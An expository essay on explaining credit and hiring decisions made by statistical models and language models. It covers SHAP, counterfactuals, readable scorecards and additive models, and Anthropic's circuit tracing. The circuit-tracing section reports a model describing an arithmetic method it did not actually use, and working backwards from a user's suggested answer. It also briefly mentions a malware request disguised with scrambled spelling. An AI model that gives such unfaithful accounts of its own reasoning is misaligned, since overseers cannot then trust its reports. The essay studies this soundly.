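The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. As an explanation, it divides a model's output among factors. Imagine starting from a reference profile, such as an applicant with neither problem, and introducing the real applicant's facts one at a time. Each fact changes the output by some amount, which may depend on the facts already introduced. The Shapley value of a factor is the average change it makes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on this formula:

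φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out factor *i*. The term v(S) is the output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

With two factors there are two orders, so each fraction is ½. For the toy applicant's score:

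- missed payment: ½(3 − 0) + ½(5 − 2) = 3
- low income: ½(2 − 0) + ½(5 − 3) = 2

Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one number per factor, only Shapley values have three properties at once. The numbers, added to the starting value, equal the model's output. A factor that is absent gets zero. If the model changes so that a factor contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs, its number does not fall. LIME produces the same numbers if it weights its altered copies in a particular way, but its original weighting is a rule of thumb and can violate these properties.

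The proof is a strong argument for dividing an output this way rather than another. It does not establish which reference profile to use, or that an applicant needs the output divided at all.

### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues skip the division and look for the smallest change to the input that would produce a different result. Their search finds the altered input *x′* that solves

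min over *x′*, max over λ: λ( f(*x′*) − *y′* )² + d(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is large when the output for the altered input is far from the desired output *y′*. The second is the distance between the altered input and the real one. The program starts with a guess and adjusts it to reduce the total. It then raises λ to give the first term more weight, and continues until the output is close enough to *y′*. It repeats the search from several random starting points, and the different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

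To compare a change in income with a change in years of credit history, the method needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each factor by that factor's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it, and add up the results. If half of all applicants have incomes within £10,000 of the median, a £5,000 raise counts as half a unit. Adding absolute changes instead of squared ones favours solutions that alter only a few factors, which makes the explanation shorter.

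They tried this on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For one student with a below-average prediction, the search found that an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3 would have made the prediction average. A second network estimated diabetes risk from eight measurements, and the search typically changed only one or two of them.

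The toy lender doesn't require such methods, because there are only three other applicants to try, and changing either factor alone leads to approval. Changing both also works, but that would not count as an explanation under the definition in Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020). *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* requires a set of factors whose change reverses the decision, with every factor in the set needed to reverse it.

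### A score and a decision need different explanations

The contributions of 3 and 2 explain the toy applicant's score. To explain the refusal, we have to apply the Shapley formula to the decision, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. Whichever problem is introduced first leaves the approval unchanged, and the second turns it into a refusal. Each problem comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. The two problems therefore contribute equally to the refusal, even though the missed payment contributes more to the score.

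The difference becomes clearer if the lender keeps its points and changes only its threshold.

| Refuses scores above | Shapley values on the score (missed payment, low income) | Shapley values on the decision | Changes that lead to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 and 2 | ½ and ½ | Either one |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 0 | No missed payment |
| 1 | 3 and 2 | ½ and ½ | Both together |

The explanation of the score is the same in every row. In the second row it attributes 2 points to low income, although income made no difference to the refusal. Applying the formula to the decision corrects that error, but it gives each factor a weight of one half in both the first row and the third. An applicant who received those weights in a letter could not tell whether she needed one change, as in the first row, or two, as in the third.

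Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained a model on loans from the lending platform Lending Club and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated probability of default above 23 percent. In one case they let only the loan amount and the applicant's income vary. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either would have secured the loan. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed to change both, but both weights were still 0.5.

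This result favours counterfactuals when someone wants to know how to get a loan, but rankings still have a use. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a counterfactual may direct an applicant to an easy fix and never mention the facts that counted most heavily against her. They see the principal reasons in a US adverse action notice as serving a different purpose, telling her what the lender held against her. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to select those reasons. A lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed or with the average for all applicants, but neither comparison shows what would have changed the decision.

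### Proxies for protected traits

A lender's model may still use race after the lender deletes race from its files. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that AI systems can easily reconstruct age, gender and socio-economic status from shopping or healthcare data. An investigator then has no race field to vary, and varying the applicant's postcode or shopping habits one at a time may miss their combined effect.

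They reply that companies should collect data on protected traits, for testing only, under rules that keep it from everyone else in the organisation. Without this data, nobody can tell which other facts stand in for the trait. This seems statistically right, but it means asking people for the information they least want a lender to have.

Even when the file records the trait, a counterfactual can reveal that a model relies on it but can't rule that out. In the law school experiment, the search changed the race of the two black students as well as their exam scores, which revealed that the network treated race as relevant. For the three white students it changed only the exam score, so a white student who read her own explanation would have had no sign that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend large-scale statistical analysis for detecting bias. This analysis still compares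 inputs with outputs, so the proxy problem is a weaker objection to probing in general than to using one person's explanation to show that a system is fair.

### Altered applicants who could not exist

Changing facts one at a time can produce profiles that match no real person. In an early version of the law school experiment, Wachter and colleagues used a cruder measure of distance, and the search returned race values of 0.3 and −0.4, although only 0 and 1 had any meaning. After they restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The better distance measure removed the absurd grades. SHAP has a related weakness. Its common shortcuts assume that factors vary independently, so it may test combinations that are rare or impossible.

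Limiting the permitted values does not account for the fact that changing one input can also change another. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose it tells an applicant that she needs to earn $5,000 more. If she takes a better-paid job, her length of employment goes back to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she stays and waits for a raise, her length of employment grows in the meantime, and a smaller raise might be enough.

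Wachter and colleagues reply that a search can change several facts together, such as career and income. They also argue that assuming independence does little harm when someone is checking her file for mistakes, because a clerical error in one entry does not usually alter the others. That defence works for explanation but less well for recourse, because a lender can correctly state what the model would do with a different file and still give bad advice. The model may also have changed by the time she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a set period, which would solve this last problem.

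### Inputs that are not human concepts

Unlike income, a pixel is not a concept that people use. The smallest change to an image that changes a classifier's answer is often a scatter of pixel adjustments too small to see. This is an excellent counterfactual by the mathematical definition but useless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals will not be reliable for images until researchers can better describe what separates realistic images from unrealistic ones.

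LIME switches whole patches of an image on and off, rather than individual pixels. This helps only when what the model responds to is located in a patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No set of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues would train systems to translate raw inputs into human terms, which they expect to work best when the law states in advance which terms matter. They admit that even then, constructing the right comparison is hard. To test whether a security camera discriminates by gender, an investigator would need a second face identical to the first except for gender. If a factor nobody anticipated comes up in a lawsuit, the system may be unable to address it without new training data. A court could then draw an inference against the company, as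 it does when a company lacks other records it should have kept.

### Many true answers

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found six counterfactual explanations for one refused Lending Club applicant and fifteen for another, although SHAP had ranked the same factors highest for both applicants. The only explanation the two had in common was that the loan was too large.

The list also depends on what counts as a normal value. Fernández-Loría and colleagues first replaced each fact with the average for all borrowers. The first applicant's $28,000 loan was $16,122 above that average, and reducing it to the average was enough for approval. They then used the value they would expect for an approved applicant with otherwise similar characteristics. Her loan was only $123 above this new value, and the only remaining explanation was that her income was $32,568 below the expected amount, though both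 explanations describe the same model correctly.

In practice, the lender has to choose among such answers. Barocas and colleagues object that this gives the lender a good deal of power. A well-meaning lender has to guess what is best for the applicant, and a less scrupulous one can mention the change that suits its own business. Fernández-Loría and colleagues would have the search score each change by how hard it is to make, so that the explanation for a heart disease warning would suggest changing daily habits but never changing sex. But the applicant knows better than the lender how hard each change would be for her.

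The obvious remedy is to give her several different explanations, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. This weakens the argument from trade secrets, because each additional explanation reveals more of the model. If the toy lender reported both of its counterfactuals, it would disclose nearly its whole decision rule. Wachter and colleagues rely on "reasonable limitations" on the number of explanations but do not say what would be reasonable.

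Better software will not remove the need to choose. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine properties that one might want from a method and prove that no method can have them all. For example, a method that always finds an answer and names only facts that differ from the applicant's own cannot also guarantee, for every model, a different decision whatever else is true of her. They also show that the compatible combinations lead to five distinct types of counterfactual, and that nearly all existing methods produce the same type.

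The distinction affects what a lender can truthfully say. The lender can tell the applicant who earned £30,000 and needed £45,000 that a particular higher income would have got her the loan, but not that any other income would have, since it would also have refused her at £25,000. The sentence "we refused you because of your income" could mean either.

### The cost of the search

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of factors. Twelve factors have 4,096 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion, so SHAP estimates the values, for instance from a sample of the combinations. LIME takes less computation than exact Shapley values. In 2016, LIME running on a laptop explained a prediction that combined 1,000 decision trees in less than three seconds, although explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes.

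Finding the *closest* counterfactual can be much harder. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the proven results on this problem. Efficient methods exist for a single decision tree or a simple weighted sum. For standard neural networks and large collections of trees, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

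Artelt and colleagues prove that it is also hard to find a counterfactual that is nearly the closest. They consider a version of the objective used by Wachter and colleagues, which adds the error in the output to the size of the change, for models whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large multiple of the lowest possible. The result covers neural networks with just one hidden layer, collections of decision trees, and models that classify a case by the most similar earlier cases.

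These theorems are about the worst case. Artelt and colleagues point out that quick, imperfect searches often give useful explanations, and that the difficulty for continuous quantities such as exact income is largely unknown. A counterfactual is also easy to check once found, because one run of the model shows whether the change works. A lender with a complicated model can therefore promise that a certain change would have led to approval, but may be unable to promise that no smaller change would have been enough. If a regulator wanted the second promise, some kinds of model would be unsuitable, which Artelt and colleagues think could be the case for some applications.

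### When a language model reads the application

A lender begins in the same way when it probes a language model that reads loan applications. It saves the application and the instructions it gave the model, changes a passage and runs the model again. An older technique for document classification, which Fernández-Loría and colleagues generalise, searches for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classification. In a loan file, removing sentences or facts would usually work better than removing words, because deleting single words can leave text that no applicant would write.

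Suppose the missed payment appears in both the applicant's letter and her bank statement. Deleting either mention may change nothing, because the other remains, and a lender that removes one passage at a time would then wrongly conclude that the missed payment was irrelevant. Testing sets of passages would show that the two mentions matter together. The lender also has to decide what to replace the deleted text with. A file that doesn't mention missed payments is different from one that states there were none, and the omission itself might make the model more likely to refuse. If the model sometimes gives different answers to the same text, a single rerun is weak evidence, so the lender has to compare how often the model refuses each version.

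Free text is also full of proxies. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a language model that services loans and has no field for gender but infers it from customers' names. They created an artificial log of 6,000 accounts and planted a bias against customers whom the model took to be women. Among accounts with similar risk, their audit found that the model proposed harsh measures, such as freezing an account, 6 percentage points more often for those customers. Because the bias was planted, this result tests the audit and does not measure how common such bias is. The model also inferred the wrong gender for 902 customers, 314 of whom faced a harsh measure. An audit that used customers' actual gender would not identify a man as a victim if the model froze his account because it took him for a woman.

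This audit took the inferred gender from the model's written reasoning, so it did not rely on inputs and outputs alone. An outsider could instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend such a test, using different surnames, to detect caste bias in India. If the model treated the two applications differently, the outsider would know that the name mattered. But a name can suggest gender, caste, religion and region at once, and the test would not show which of these the model had inferred.

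## The view that the deciding model should itself be readable

Probing is necessary only when nobody can read the model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, people should use models whose calculations a person can follow directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

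Her main argument is that a simpler model used to explain an opaque one must differ from it somewhere. If it reproduced everything the opaque model computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the opaque version. Even if the explanation is right in 90 percent of cases, a refused applicant can't tell whether it is right in her own case.

Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs may identify the wrong factors. Most tools for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in US data. A second model could reproduce such a tool's predictions quite well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", even though the tool never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple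 model to the scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

This argument works well against explanations that stand in for the model, as LIME's do. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model. Rudin objects that counterfactuals don't help anyone combine the model's output with facts that aren't in its data. COMPAS, for example, doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know this, whereas a published formula would make the omission obvious.

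An explanation that is wrong in places may also be good enough to meet a particular legal duty. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes tests of explanation tools from seven vendors, and several free ones, on four credit card models, the most complex of which was a neural network trained on several hundred factors. Some tools reliably identified the factors that mattered for regulatory purposes, even in complex models, but no tool was best at every task.

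### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

The first toy lender, with its 3 points and 2 points, uses a *scorecard*. Rudin gives a real one with five lines, which the RiskSLIM algorithm produced to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A score of 0 means a 26.9 percent risk, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, one point for his record and one for his age. He can check both facts and see that the same record at age 30 would have given him a 50 percent risk.

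A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the case. The second toy lender has a list with a single rule. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules from Florida data, and they predict an arrest within two years for:

1. men aged 18 to 20
2. otherwise, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
3. otherwise, anyone with more than three prior offences

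Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. Quoting the rule that applied explains a prediction, but the explanation can be incomplete. For a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, the first rule applies, so the stated factors are his age and sex, even though the third rule would have predicted his arrest at any age.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

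If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Problems of this kind are computationally hard in general, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute by ruling out large groups of lists at once.

A *generalized additive model* replaces the points with curves, so that risk can rise steeply with age in one range and stay flat in another. Its formula is

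g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + f₁(*x*₁) + f₂(*x*₂) + … + fₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability *p* of a yes. The function g converts *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The term β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve showing one factor's contribution. Some versions add terms for pairs of factors, each of which a reader can view as a heat map.

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes how one popular version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns its curves. It fits a very small decision tree that uses one factor to predict the remaining error, then does the same with the next factor, cycling through the factors as many as ten thousand times. The trees for each factor add up to its curve. To explain a decision, the lender reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and sorts the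 results. These are the numbers the model added, so unlike SHAP's estimates, they involve no approximation.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

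The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

The researchers knew how to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, which converts a weighted sum of factors into a probability. This model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

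Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma effect reappeared, and the model's curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier and more aggressive care. The rule-based system had missed the chest pain pattern, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, so a readable model can also fail to reveal a problem.

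Besides a readable model, the discovery required people who knew that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients and how hospitals treated them. Nobody confirmed that the neural networks had learned the same rule. The 2015 paper calls it certain, but in his slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) wrote only that the network "probably did". The researchers could have tested this by changing the asthma entry and rerunning the network. But they would have had to suspect asthma first or work through all 46 factors, whereas they could see the rule directly in the readable model.

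It is less clear how to repair such a model. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes a 2022 edit that deletes the asthma term. These patients then get an average predicted risk, which may still be too low. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests recording the intensity of care as a factor and retraining the model, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk.

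### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful factors. Studies that test this usually compare models by AUC, which for credit is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The largest credit comparison here is in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a FinRegLab study that used US credit bureau records. The opaque models in the table all combine many decision trees.

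| Data | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best opaque model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Hospital readmission (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Lending Club loans (Schwartz and colleagues) | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| US credit bureau records (Zhao and Cochran) | 0.865 | not tested | 0.883 |

The additive models match or slightly beat the opaque ones wherever a study tested both. The pneumonia row leaves out the 1990s neural network, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data and so did about as well as the additive model. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, so their result is better evidence that the additive model matches opaque models than that it beats them. They also found that ten factors did nearly as well as the full set of more than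 80.

Plain logistic regression, the traditional choice for credit, does lose some accuracy, as the 0.018 gap in the last row shows. Zhao and Cochran simulated how this seemingly small gap would affect applicants. At a cut-off typical of cautious lenders, the opaque model raised the approval rate from 65.2 to 67.7 percent, while approving fewer people who went on to default. Among people with recent serious problems on their credit record, approvals rose from 8.5 to 13.1 percent. A less accurate model therefore harms applicants as well as the bank, since some people who would have repaid don't get a loan.

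That comparison does not isolate the effect of readability, because the logistic models used a small selection of factors while the opaque model could use nearly everything in the data. An additive model might close much of the gap, as it did for hospital readmission, but the study did not include one.

The gap has sometimes been much larger. On another pneumonia dataset from the 1990s, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Rudin replies that comparisons on fixed data miss the main benefit of readable models, which is that they help people notice errors and correct the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and fixing problems that the readable models revealed helped much more than switching algorithms.

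She also points out that the three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Because experts designed COMPAS by hand, the comparison shows that a proprietary score can be needlessly long, but not that three rules can match the best machine learning. A longer form also leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

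Rudin suggests barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. None of the credit laws described earlier imposes either requirement. She expects companies that sell predictions to resist, since few customers would keep paying for a model made up of three rules they could copy down.

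### When a readable model is hard to read

The hospital readmission model has 4,456 terms, but Caruana and colleagues show that a patient's prediction can still be explained by sorting the terms for that patient. For a patient with a 93 percent predicted risk, the top four terms were the total number of hospital stays and the numbers in the past year, six months and three months. Heavy use of an antibiotic and a heart drug came next.

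Those six terms add about 1.5 to the patient's log-odds. Raising the risk from the average of 8.9 percent to 93 percent requires an increase of about 5, so the six largest terms account for only about 30 percent of it. The four largest, which all measure how often the patient has been in hospital, account for about 22 percent. If this were a credit model, a notice with four reasons would be accurate but leave out most of the calculation. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) accordingly treats additive models as harder to understand than models small enough for a person to work through.

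Pairs of factors can be puzzling even in a much smaller model. In the Lending Club data, Schwartz and colleagues found a pair term suggesting that people with high incomes and small loans were *more* likely to default, although each factor's own curve showed the opposite. Including as many as nine pair terms improved their model by at most 0.4 percent, so they suggest that lenders can sometimes leave them out.

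A simple formula also doesn't help if its inputs are obscure. Zhao and Cochran derived 1,976 factors from bank account records, including how a customer's recent balances rank against her past ones. A scorecard could assign points to that ranking, but few applicants would know what it meant. Familiar labels can mislead too. In the pneumonia data, 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or someone had assumed it was normal.

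A readable curve also doesn't show people what to change. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves reflect correlations and would shift if someone added or removed other factors. An applicant can see how many points she lost for her short employment history, but not whether staying in her job would make her more likely to repay.

### Language models

These methods do not carry over well to a language model that reads the whole application. Additive models are competitive with opaque ones when the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful factors, according to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*. Single words are not factors of that kind, because an additive model that scored each word separately would give "missed" the same weight in "I missed a payment" and "I have never missed a payment".

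A lender can keep the deciding model readable by using a language model only to extract facts from the application, such as income and missed payments, and a scorecard to make the decision. The applicant can then check each extracted fact against her own documents, even though nobody can read how the language model found it. But the decision can't take into account anything the language model might have noticed that the scorecard doesn't include.

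Some researchers have tried to make the language model itself more readable. In 2023 a group at Stanford University built Backpack, which gives each word several fixed components of meaning and bases its predictions on a weighted sum of them. People can inspect what each component contributes, much as they can with an additive model. But an ordinary neural network sets the weights, so the reasons for the weights remain hidden. Backpack needed 170 million parameters to predict text as well as a standard model with 124 million.

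In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which most connections have a weight of zero, so there are far fewer connections to follow. They could trace simple behaviours, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching quotation mark. But for a model of a given size, removing more connections made it less capable. The researchers also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections, and large language models have billions.

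Rudin's proposed rule would therefore still allow companies to use opaque language models for tasks that no readable model can do. But readable models can often handle lending. If a bank already has applicants' incomes, debts and payment histories in a table, the language model should be compared with an additive model trained on that table.

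## The view that the model's internal computation should be traced

For decisions that depend on whole documents, a bank may have no readable model that works as well as a language model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would trace what happens inside the language model when it refuses a particular application. They argue that even extensive testing of the model's behaviour can leave the reason for a decision undetermined.

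### How identical behaviour can hide different reasons

The two toy lenders make the same decision in all four rows of the table, although one adds points and the other refuses only applicants who have both problems. Suppose an applicant with a good income has missed two payments, and the first lender adds 3 points for each. It gives her 6 points and refuses her, while the second lender approves her because her income is not low. Nobody could have predicted this from the table, which records only whether an applicant has missed any payments. A language model can receive any text as input, so testers can try only a tiny share of the possible applications. Two models that agree on every application tested may still disagree on the next one.

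Behavioural tests can also miss the use of a forbidden trait. Imagine a lender that keeps the points and the threshold of 4 but secretly adds 1 point for applicants of a certain race. Those applicants can score 1, 3, 4 or 6 instead of 0, 2, 3 or 5. Only the highest score in each list exceeds 4, so an investigator who changes the race on every application will see no decision change. If the lender later lowers its threshold to 3, it will refuse an applicant of that race who has a missed payment and a good income, and approve an otherwise identical applicant of another race. Anyone who could read the formula would have found the extra point before the threshold changed.

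The lender was scoring people by race all along, though a defender of probing could correctly reply that race made no difference to any decision until the threshold changed. The scoring matters because the commentary on Regulation B refers to the factors "actually considered or scored".

Records of past decisions are even less informative than experiments. When a lender refuses one racial group more often, part of the gap may arise because the lender uses race directly, and part may come from differences in income and debt that past discrimination has shaped. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) explains that records alone cannot separate the two, because unmeasured factors such as wage discrimination and neighbourhood disinvestment affect both people's finances and their credit outcomes. Rerunning the model with only the race changed avoids this problem, but it can still miss the hidden point.

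### How researchers trace one output

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a tracing method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how the method works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

A model of this kind processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Attention layers carry information from one word to another, and MLP layers process the information at each word. The units of the MLP layers, called neurons, are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The method therefore replaces them with units that are easier to label:

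1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from *features*. For Claude 3.5 Haiku there are 30 million of these, but only around a hundred are active at any one word.
2. Label features by reading the texts that activate them. A feature might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.
3. Run this substitute on one prompt. Wherever its activations differ from the original model's, add a correction, called an error node. Copy the attention patterns from the original.
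4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The resulting diagram of contributions is an *attribution graph*.
5. Delete the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output, and group features with related meanings by hand.
6. Suppress or inject a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

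Training in step 1 minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + a penalty for active features

where *y* is the real output of an MLP layer, *ŷ* is the substitute's version of it, and the sum covers all layers. In step 4, the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

A(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is how active *s* is and *w* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The contributions to a feature add up to a total, and the feature becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. Each feature therefore works much like the toy lender's score and threshold.

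Step 6 is necessary because the graph describes the substitute, which may not work the same way as the original. Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate this step on an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and injected features for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

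A similar intervention could help when a loan file mentions a missed payment twice and deleting one mention doesn't change the model's output. Suppressing the features for missed payments could remove the effect of both mentions, but only if the model represents them with the same features.

### The sum of 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, where features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they gave 95.

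When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. They traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Both methods give 95, so a tester who saw only correct sums could not have told which one the model used.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In one academic citation, it helped the model work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Replacing it with the feature for adding two 9s changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998, as the researchers expected. This is better evidence than the graph alone, because the prediction changed in the original model.

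Another trace concerned a cosine that the model couldn't calculate. The user had suggested an answer, and the model worked backwards from it to find an intermediate step that would fit. The equivalent in lending would be a model that reads a loan officer's note recommending refusal and then finds reasons to match.

### How often a trace succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and say that even in these, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. A lender has to explain every refusal, so a method that works for one prompt in four would not be enough by itself, although it might help investigate particular complaints.

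Some of the failures would matter for lending. The graphs did not explain why the model paid attention to one part of a text and not another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, the answer "B" came from a feature that is active after "(B)", but the graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. If a lender asked a model to answer "A" for approval or "B" for refusal, the trace could also omit the reasons for the decision. Anthropic has since extended its graphs to cover attention, though many questions about attention remain open.

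Error nodes cause a different problem, because nobody can interpret them or trace them back any further. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find what had triggered the refusal.

A decision can also depend on something absent. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model invented an answer about a familiar person therefore requires knowing why those features were inactive, but a standard graph shows only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person. Missing proof of income in an applicant's file would pose the same difficulty, and the lender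 would need a comparison case, as it does when it probes the model from outside.

Finally, the substitute doesn't fully match the original. On a smaller test model, it predicted the same next word or piece of a word only half the time before the researchers added corrections. The graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects the researchers measured in the original. The graphs can therefore help researchers decide what to test, but they aren't accurate enough to rely on without testing.

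### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Other researchers look for one thing inside the model, such as its representation of race, instead of tracing the full computation. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for hiring. They gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the names, so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over all four.

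In a simple version of the test, the instructions almost eliminated the gaps in interview rates. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for the open model Mistral Small, and to between 6 and 9 points for three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study's headline figure is up to 12 points, but some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even after the researchers removed phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

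*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that language models commonly give women higher scores when evaluating candidates, but that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task and job description are worded. A company therefore can't assume it knows which group its model disadvantages.

These results are good evidence for the concern about untested cases, since models that passed a simple test failed a more realistic one. But better behavioural testing was enough to find the problem. Karvonen and Marks changed names and compared answers, and they looked inside the models only to fix the gaps they had found.

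To do so, they used a separate set of artificial examples to find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes the two groups. They subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other, divided by how much each number normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u*. They then changed each activation *v* to

*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

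where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the reading of *v* along the direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings. If the averages were 6 and 2, for instance, the edit would give every candidate a reading of 4 and leave the rest of the activation alone. Karvonen and Marks applied this at every word and in every layer, for both race and gender.

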